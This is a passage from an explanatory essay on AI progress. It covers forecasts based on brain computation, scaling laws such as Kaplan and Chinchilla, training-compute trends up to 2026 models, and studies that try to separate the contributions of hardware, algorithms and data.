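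Yudkowsky illustrates this with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, so he thinks a forecast based on matching the brain's computation is just as bad.

The analogy works well against Moravec and Kurzweil, as the mobile phone that played grandmaster chess shows. It works less well against Cotra, because more training compute usually makes a neural network more able, while more watts don't in themselves make a computer more able. Her model depended on this link between training compute and ability, which has held so far. The objection is stronger against the biological part of her model, because if the brain turned out to perform 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s, the forecast would have been different but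 AI would have progressed in the same way since 2020.

Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits it exactly, with a median forecast of 2050. This is a good reason to suspect that forecasters adjust uncertain numbers until the answer sounds reasonable, but it can't show that they do.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that the model was better for setting a latest date for human-level AI than for predicting when it would arrive. He argued that if training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, human-level AI should arrive by the time someone can afford to do that, and sooner if anyone finds a cheaper way. A new method would therefore bring it earlier than forecast without invalidating the reasoning. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's predictions looked impressive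 compared with the usual assumption that human-level AI was far off.

This is a good defence of the method, and an arrival around 2030 would be consistent with a limit of 2050. But it doesn't fully fit the report, in which Cotra recommended treating the result as a rough central estimate. A reader who planned around 2050 would have been badly misled. Yudkowsky also objected in his original critique that even a limit assumed too much, because nobody knew whether the brute-force method would work at all. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stall at about the level he imagined for GPT-4.

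Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, so he was probably wrong about that. The test isn't quite clean, because developers also changed the models' design and training. For instance, Kimi K3 and many other leading models now use mixture-of-experts, a technique Yudkowsky said might make training cheaper, though he doubted it would succeed. Alexander concludes that the completely new approach Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect human-level AI well before 2050.

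### Why a rough brain estimate can give a good date

When computing grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing moves the date by only a few years. In Cotra's model, a brain that does ten times as much computing requires a larger network, which needs more data, so training compute rises by up to 100 times. That delays the date by less than four years at the growth rate she first expected, or about two at the actual rate. Moving from Carlsmith's central figure to either end of his main range changes the date by about seven years at the expected rate, or four at the actual one.

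The growth rate matters more. Going from 10^23 to 10^33 FLOP takes 18 years if effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, but only 10 years if it grows 10.7 times. Those rates would give 2038 and 2030. (Cotra's median was later than 2038 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training became very expensive.)

A correct date is weak evidence for a forecaster's theory of the brain. Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra used different estimates of the brain's computing power and disagreed about what a machine would need, yet each arrived at a date in the first half of this century. All three extrapolated fast growth in computing, which was the most important part of their reasoning.

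### Brain size and ability in animals and people

Moravec wrote that human and animal brain sizes would imply how much computing a machine needs. If so, animals with more neural hardware should generally be more able. The African elephant is the clearest problem for this idea. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, about three times as many as in a human's. By Moravec's method, an elephant would have the computing power of about three people.

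The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's explanation is that the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex matters more than the total. Nearly 98% of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, perhaps because controlling the trunk takes so many. Its cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. She estimates that the other great apes have 6 to 9 billion cortical neurons.

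She also explains why brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Rodent species with more neurons also have larger neurons, so brain weight grows much faster than the neuron count. Primate neurons stay about the same size across species, so primate brains can hold far more of them per gram. She calculated that a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. A human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so on this account people stand out because they have the largest primate brain. Herculano-Houzel suggests that cooking made a brain this large possible by providing enough energy to run it.

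The long-finned pilot whale is a serious exception. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) estimated that its neocortex has 37.2 billion neurons, nearly twice as many as a human's by a similar counting method. Herculano-Houzel had expected whales to have fewer than people, and the different methods used for different species make the comparison uncertain. Whale intelligence is also hard to test, since whales have no hands and live in the sea. Still, no known ability of pilot whales suggests twice a person's general intelligence. If the count is right, we can't explain an animal's ability by its number of cortical neurons without also considering how they connect and what the animal learns.

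Comparisons among people support the same conclusion, though only over a narrow range of brain sizes. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. This means brain volume is associated with about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared). People whose brains are one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average would be expected to score 3.6 IQ points higher on average.

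Researchers worried that journals had favoured positive results. Nave and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, therefore registered their analysis in advance and used data from 13,608 people in UK Biobank, a large health study. They found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and scores on an intelligence test, after accounting for height, age, sex and social background. The test was short, which makes scores less reliable and probably lowers the correlation. Cox and colleagues (2019) combined four tests from the same study to estimate general intelligence and found a correlation of 0.28, which leaves more than 90% of the variation unexplained.

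These correlations are real but too weak to predict a person's ability from the size of their brain. Healthy adult brains rarely differ in volume by a factor of two, so the correlations can't rule out a larger effect over a wider range of sizes. AI developers can test the effect of size much better, because they can make one network thousands of times larger than another while keeping the design and data similar.

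## Scaling laws and the claim that progress is mainly scale

AI developers have trained the same kind of network at many sizes and found that more training compute lowers a language model's pretraining loss by a fairly predictable amount, though each tenfold increase lowers it by less than the one before. Companies have kept paying for more compute, and one 2026 training run used nearly 200,000 times as much as GPT-2 did in 2019. Scale was almost certainly necessary for today's AI, but it is harder to show that scale explains most of the progress, because some of the best recent models used less training compute than models they outperformed.

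### Three claims about scale

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power eventually beat methods based on human knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributes this pattern to the falling price of computing. The computing power available hardly changes during a single project, so researchers gain most by building in human knowledge of the problem. Soon afterwards they can afford far more computing power, and a program that can use it does better.

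This history is good evidence that general methods work better than hand-written knowledge, but not that hardware matters more than methods. Researchers had to invent and improve search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends. Chess programs also kept improving after Deep Blue, until one running on a mobile phone could play at grandmaster level.

After OpenAI announced GPT-3, Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Branwen took this as support for the "strong scaling hypothesis". On this view, once researchers have a design that works at any size, training larger networks will produce more sophisticated behaviour, because that behaviour helps with the training task.

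Leaders of AI companies have made similar claims. Branwen quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the ideas behind neural networks already existed, but data, computing power and "conviction" were missing. In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

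People who say that AI progress is "mainly scale" could mean any of these:

- Scale is necessary. Nobody could have built today's models with the computers of 2016.
- Scale is sufficient, given current methods. Larger versions of existing networks would be enough to reach human-level AI. This is Branwen's strong hypothesis.
- Scale accounts for most past gains. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) takes this view and calls the story of AI progress "dominated by scale".

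Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, if every advance required both a bigger computer and a new method, scale would be necessary but not sufficient, and it might be impossible to say whether the computer or the method contributed more.

### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of scale. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the parameters, the text or the compute, as long as the other two weren't in short supply. For compute, the curve is:

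*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

*L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how the model divides it into tokens. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times more compute.

The network's shape made little difference. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. This is evidence that size matters more than the details of a transformer, but it doesn't show how much developers gained by choosing transformers.

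Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a company with ten times more compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Developers largely followed this advice and trained several leading models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens each, even though the models differed greatly in size.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the advice was wrong. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times more compute should use about 3.2 times more of each. The disagreement arose partly from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and which developers normally lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured some losses partway through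 training. Those losses were higher than shorter runs with schedules matched to their length would have reached, which distorted the estimate of how much text a model needs.

Hoffmann's team tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on more than four times as much text. It did better on a large range of tests, which showed that progress was possible without extra compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

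### What ten times more compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with this formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

- *L* is the pretraining loss. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.
- *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text.
- *N* is the number of parameters. The term *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from having a limited model.
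- *D* is the number of training tokens. The term *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from having limited text and training.
- *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the results. *A* and *B* set the size of the two extra losses, and *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink.

The constants in the original paper were a poor fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 models from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that rounding had made the printed constants worse. The original fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The new fit gives about 20:

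*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or 1.974. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Chinchilla's total was therefore about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The table shows what happens when compute grows tenfold and the developer splits the increase equally between parameters and text:

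| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 2.7%, or 3.5% with the original constants. Kaplan's formula gives 11% partly because it has no *E*, so it treats all of the loss as removable.

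Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the removable loss that is left. Equal steps in loss therefore cost more and more. The first step of 0.053 takes 10 times more compute, and a second step of the same size takes about 50 times more again. A third would bring the loss slightly below *E*, which is impossible under the formula. (The estimate of *E* has a standard error of 0.03, so the exact point at which the steps run out is uncertain.)

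Branwen's account of training may explain why the returns shrink. A model first learns patterns that appear in every sentence, such as common letters and words. The remaining patterns are rarer, such as facts that matter in one passage out of millions, so the model needs much more text for each to appear often enough to be learned.

The formula is a good guide within the range of the experiments, but the last rows of the table go far beyond that range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further researchers extrapolate to larger amounts of compute. The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for Gopher's compute, Hoffmann's methods gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters with one collection of text and 73 billion with another.

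A small fall in loss can still represent a useful skill. Branwen compares a model that guesses randomly between "he" and "she" with one that always chooses correctly. Their losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character, because pronouns are a small part of any text. But the formula can't predict which skills a model will gain as its loss falls, and Branwen knew of nobody who could.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

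Most companies no longer publish their training compute, so the later figures in this table are estimates. Most come from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article. The GPT-3 figure is from Branwen, and the Grok 4 figure is from Epoch AI. The GPT-4.5 figure is based on an assumed tenfold increase over GPT-4's compute.

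| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | About 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Nearly 10^27 |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers have used more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Runs can't keep getting longer for long, because those of more than about nine months make little economic sense and the largest may reach that length around 2027.

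Training compute for OpenAI's own models has grown less steadily. It grew about eightfold a year from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but only about threefold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Yet AI didn't progress more slowly in the later period.

The largest models were often not the best ones either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Some models used more but did not clearly outperform them.

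Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who helped lead the 2020 scaling-law study, gave a more recent example in December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is under five times GPT-4's compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the total includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that Anthropic's very largest models may be exceptions.

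These figures are strong evidence that bigger training runs don't explain most of the progress since GPT-4, but weaker evidence that hardware as a whole doesn't. For instance, a developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and the smaller model's compute total may leave out the computing used to write that text.

### GPT-4.5 as a test

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a public test of larger-scale pretraining. The company aimed for another tenfold increase in compute and had to spread the training over several groups of computers because no single group was large enough. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists the model's price as 15 times GPT-4o's for input text and 10 times for output text.

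Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, which added to headlines saying that scaling was dead. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI itself considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

But GPT-4.5 did about as well as the earlier trend predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months in 2024, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so differences between the models should mainly reflect their compute. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the score this trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. Meta's models are an imperfect guide to OpenAI's, but the result is reasonable evidence that scaling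 hadn't stopped working.

Figures published in December 2026 help explain the disappointment. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports a pretraining loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5, a fall of 3%. With the additional pretraining, the score on a capability index that Anthropic uses rose 10 points, from 127 to 137. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, 22 points above GPT-4o, although its loss of 0.902 was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

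The main difference was that o3 is a reasoning model. After pretraining, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it to work through a problem at length before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't measure this second stage. (Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 scaling-law study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

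Reasoning training was also much cheaper to expand than pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. If pretraining costs $200 million and later training costs $2 million, tripling pretraining adds $400 million, while tripling later training adds $4 million. Expanding reasoning training also improved models at least as much as expanding pretraining did, so OpenAI applied more of it to a smaller model than GPT-4.5. The result, GPT-5, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks and took less compute to train.

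This was partly a success for scaling, since reinforcement learning also improves with more compute, but researchers first had to find a way to make that compute useful. Epoch AI expected the savings to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Bhatia's figure for GPT-6 Astra, nearly five times as high, suggests that the prediction was right.

### Has the age of scaling ended?

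Sutskever changed his emphasis after leaving OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could follow a known recipe. He doubted that 100 times more scale alone would transform AI, and expected research to matter most again.

Progress has not slowed since then. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The faster rate began with a new training method, which supports Sutskever's point about research. But companies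 also kept increasing compute, so his ages of scaling and research overlap.

An earlier essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, made the stronger prediction that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. AI models have now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so this was clearly wrong about AI. But those models had more than extra pretraining, so their success doesn't show that Branwen's strong hypothesis was right. Nobody has tested whether GPT-3's methods would have been enough at a much larger scale.

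The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the smooth scaling-law curves often cited as a success also show that a model needs vastly more compute for a modest improvement in accuracy. He has also argued that much of the gain from reasoning models comes from letting them think for longer, which takes extra compute every time they are used.

Ord is right about the curves, but poor returns did not prevent fast progress while compute was growing fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 17 months. Small falls in loss have also brought useful abilities, so the percentage fall in loss is a bad measure of value.

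His objection is more serious for the future. Epoch AI finds that the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold each year. It puts the cost of training Grok 4 in 2025 at about $500 million, and at that rate a leading run in 2030 would cost around $260 billion. It seems doubtful that costs will keep rising this fast until then, although Epoch AI says the trends appear set to continue. Epoch AI also notes that the top companies have been growing faster than the world's supply of AI computing. Once they use most of that supply, they can grow only as fast as the supply does, unless spending on data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, accelerates.

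Text could run out too. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run that used all of it would need about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 27 times GPT-6 Astra's total, a level that training compute growing fivefold a year would reach in about two years.

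Developers can extend this limit in several ways. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as useful as training on new text, with diminishing returns after that. Models can also write training material, and reinforcement learning can use problems whose answers a program can check, though people still have to design good problems. A shortage of text would therefore make scaling harder and more dependent on new methods, but would not necessarily stop it.

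### Hardware also buys experiments

Companies use much of their hardware to find better methods, although the debate usually treats hardware and methods as competing explanations for progress. An idea that helps a small network may fail in a large one, so researchers test it at several sizes and extrapolate. Hoffmann's team, for example, used more than 400 training runs to discover that models needed more text.

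Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training. In 2024, most research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

Using half of its computing capacity at a third of peak speed, OpenAI could have repeated GPT-4's training computation in about two weeks at the end of 2023, and in about 20 hours two years later. Researchers with that much more computing power can try many more ideas and test them on models closer in size to the ones they plan to release.

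GPT-5 shows how a shortage of hardware can limit the use of a training method. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply its new reasoning training at GPT-4.5's scale partly because the necessary experiments would have taken too much time and compute. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

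Branwen attributed a similar view to DeepMind in 2020, calling it the "weak scaling hypothesis". On this view, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms, and compute is valuable as "a more powerful tool" for searching for them.

Sutskever replied in the 2025 interview that important ideas have not needed the largest computers of their time. AlexNet, which began the deep-learning boom, was trained on two GPUs, and the experiments that introduced the transformer in 2017 used no more than 64. This is a good argument against measuring a laboratory's inventiveness by its number of chips. But both examples are famous successes, and counting only those leaves out the computing used on failed ideas. Researchers also needed much larger experiments to discover how well transformers would work at scale.

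Nobody has measured how much faster methods would improve with, say, ten times more hardware and the same researchers. Companies have added chips, staff and money together, so their history doesn't show the effect of hardware alone. But hardware's indirect effect, through better methods, matters for the two imaginary groups of developers in the opening section. The group with the hardware of 2026 and the methods of 2016 would soon improve its methods, because it could run experiments that nobody could afford in 2016. The group with new methods and old hardware would have no similar way to catch up. A comparison made on the first day would therefore attribute less progress to hardware than one made five years later.

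## Experiments that divide progress among computing power, data and algorithms

Several studies have estimated how much of AI's progress came from more computing power and how much from better data and algorithms. Most found that computing power contributed more, at least for the leading language models before reasoning training. But better data and algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for a given result, probably severalfold each year. Progress can't be divided exactly between them, partly because the most important new algorithm, the Transformer, seems to help far more on a large computer than on a small one.

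Computer scientists have run an experiment similar to the opening section's comparison of two imaginary groups, but with a different kind of program. SAT solvers search for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Fichte and colleagues ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so better software had helped about as much as better hardware.

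Nobody could run that test on a frontier language model, because the fastest supercomputer of 2016 would have needed more than three centuries to train GPT-6 Astra. Researchers instead run small experiments or study the records of past models.

### Measuring a compute efficiency gain

Suppose a developer needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain pretraining loss with an old method, but only 2 × 10^21 FLOP with a new one. The new method's compute efficiency gain is 5. If the gain is the same at every amount of compute, using 10^22 FLOP with the new method reaches a loss that would have taken 5 × 10^22 FLOP with the old one. Researchers call the 5 × 10^22 FLOP the effective compute.

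Now suppose the developer also gets ten times as much compute, so that effective compute rises 50-fold. More hardware alone would have raised it from 1 to 10, an increase of 9, and the new method alone would have raised it from 1 to 5, an increase of 4. These add up to 13, but the actual increase is 49. The other 36 required both, so they can't be divided between hardware and method, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part due to its width and a part due to its height.

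The usual solution is to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Hardware then accounts for log(10)/log(50), or 59%, of the increase, and the method accounts for 41%. This convention is sensible, but it divides up effective compute rather than the results people care about.

When progress is measured by test scores, the share credited to each cause can depend on which is counted first. For example, if a model scores 20%, more compute alone might raise its score to 50%, a better method alone to 40%, and both together to 60%. Compute gets 30 of the 40 extra points if it is counted first, but only 20 if it is counted second. Several of the studies below use Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. In this example, compute would get 25 points, or 63% of the gain. The average treats both causes alike, but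 there is no true share for it to estimate.

### A 22,000-fold gain in nine years

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on text from Wikipedia or an older collection called Penn Treebank. They added time to Hoffmann's scaling formula, so that each parameter and token counts for more every year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

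Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this comes to a gain of about 22,000-fold. (Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023, the years the data cover.) Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute developers actually used grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, hardware therefore accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. The million-fold figure is rounded up generously. Doubling every six months for nine years gives about 260,000-fold, which would lower hardware's share to 56%.

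They also calculated Shapley values for the improvement between pairs of well-known models. Scale, meaning larger models and more text, accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and greater efficiency for the rest. Scale accounted for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and 95% from an early Transformer in 2018 to GPT-2 a year later.

The evidence that progress was fast is much stronger than the evidence for the 22,000-fold figure. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and nine years at those rates would give an efficiency gain of anywhere from 190-fold to 17 million-fold. No two models in the data differed in efficiency by even 10,000-fold. Better algorithms and bigger training runs also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

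Anson Ho has since described another problem with the 2024 study in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The study treated all developers as equally good at any given time, although some have better algorithms and data than others. Parker Whitfill argued that this could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

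### Looking for the inventions behind the gain

If developers became 22,000 times more efficient, we should be able to name the inventions responsible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this with ablation experiments, which replace one improvement with its older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. The experiments used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

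Most of the improvements were worth little:

| Improvement | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |
| A newer activation function, which sets how a unit responds to its input | 1.17 |
| A newer way of representing word order | 1.44 |
| Rescaling numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of these changes predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but a Transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't suit it. Testing one part at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each contributed.

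Even replacing older networks with modern Transformers, including all these refinements, produced a gain of less than 10-fold at this size. Gundlach and colleagues then searched the literature for improvements they hadn't tested, such as mixture-of-experts, which they put at about 2-fold. They estimated that these untested improvements together gave less than another 10-fold. Multiplying the two gains gives less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

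### LSTMs and Transformers at different scales

The missing factor turned up when they compared networks at several sizes. Before Transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs (short for "long short-term memory"), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds with up to tens of millions of parameters and fitted a curve to each:

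- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2/*C*^0.093
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7/*C*^0.067

*C* is the training compute. The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. The table uses these curves to calculate what each network needs to reach the same loss:

| Loss | Transformer (FLOP) | LSTM (FLOP) | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 7 |
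| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25 |
| 3.5 | 4.1 × 10^18 | 6.6 × 10^20 | 160 |

Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The last row is outside the range the experiments tested, and the largest real models are much further outside it.

A second change, Hoffmann's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and text, also matters more at large scale. It makes almost no difference around 10^20 FLOP, where it roughly agrees with Kaplan's advice, but Gundlach and colleagues calculated that it gives a nearly 10-fold gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

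Extrapolating both changes to 2023 levels of compute and adding the smaller ones raised the explained gain to 6,930-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up 2,700-fold of that. Gundlach and colleagues gave the same total in their abstract for a 2026 conference, but a later revision of the paper lowers it to 3,360-fold. The gap between this and Ho's 22,000 could come from better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or many small inventions that nobody has tested.

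Both totals are only rough illustrations. Epoch AI points out that the original calculation extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. In the revision, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can give a total as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold, even when the curves are made to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments are good evidence that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do and that most of the other changes tested matter little, but they are weak evidence for how large the Transformer's advantage has become.

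### Why scale-dependent gains have no single owner

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of an algorithm that is worth 2-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000-fold at 10^25. Suppose a company starts with an older algorithm and 10^15 FLOP. Its effective compute, measured by what the older algorithm would need, depends on what it adds:

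| What the company adds | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^15 |
| The new algorithm | 2 × 10^15 |
| Ten billion times more compute | 10^25 |
| Both | 10^28 |

The algorithm alone gives a 2-fold gain, and the hardware alone gives a 10-billion-fold gain. Multiplying them predicts a 20-billion-fold gain, but the company gets a 10-trillion-fold gain, and the extra factor of 500 can't be attributed to either one alone.

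In this case, hardware's share depends on the order of counting even after taking logarithms. The total increase is 13 factors of ten. Hardware accounts for 10 of them (77%) if you count it first, but 12.7 (98%) if you count it second.

The same effect can make it look as if researchers keep inventing things when they don't. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only make their models bigger until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grows 10-fold with size, Ho's method would record another 10-fold of algorithmic progress after 2018, although nobody had a new idea. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues find that Transformers with mixture-of-experts improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs,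 but show no progress relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant 2-fold advantage.

Holding compute fixed shows roughly how much of the measured progress depended on bigger computers. Gundlach originally estimated a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, but Forethought reports that the gain would have been only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Forethought also cites two studies that found larger gains from mixture-of-experts than Gundlach assumed, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. In both, the gain grew with compute, so scale may matter even more than these figures suggest.

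This complicates the opening section's comparison between the two groups. The Transformer dates from 2017, so the group with 2016 methods would run LSTMs on enormous computers and miss a gain of hundreds or thousands of times. The group with modern methods would have Transformers, but on old computers it would get much less from them than developers do today.

Larger computers also make it easier to notice ideas whose benefits depend on scale. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that someone would soon discover it. This seems plausible for the Transformer, though it assumes that somebody tries the idea.

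Scale-dependence can't fully explain efficiency gains. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 article, although training compute didn't grow much, and considers better data a likelier cause.

### Separating data from model design

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should count data as a separate cause of progress, alongside compute and algorithms. They usually credit algorithms with everything that compute doesn't explain, but Millidge thinks a large part of it comes from better data. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues can't settle the question, because its method counts a better dataset as a gain in efficiency.

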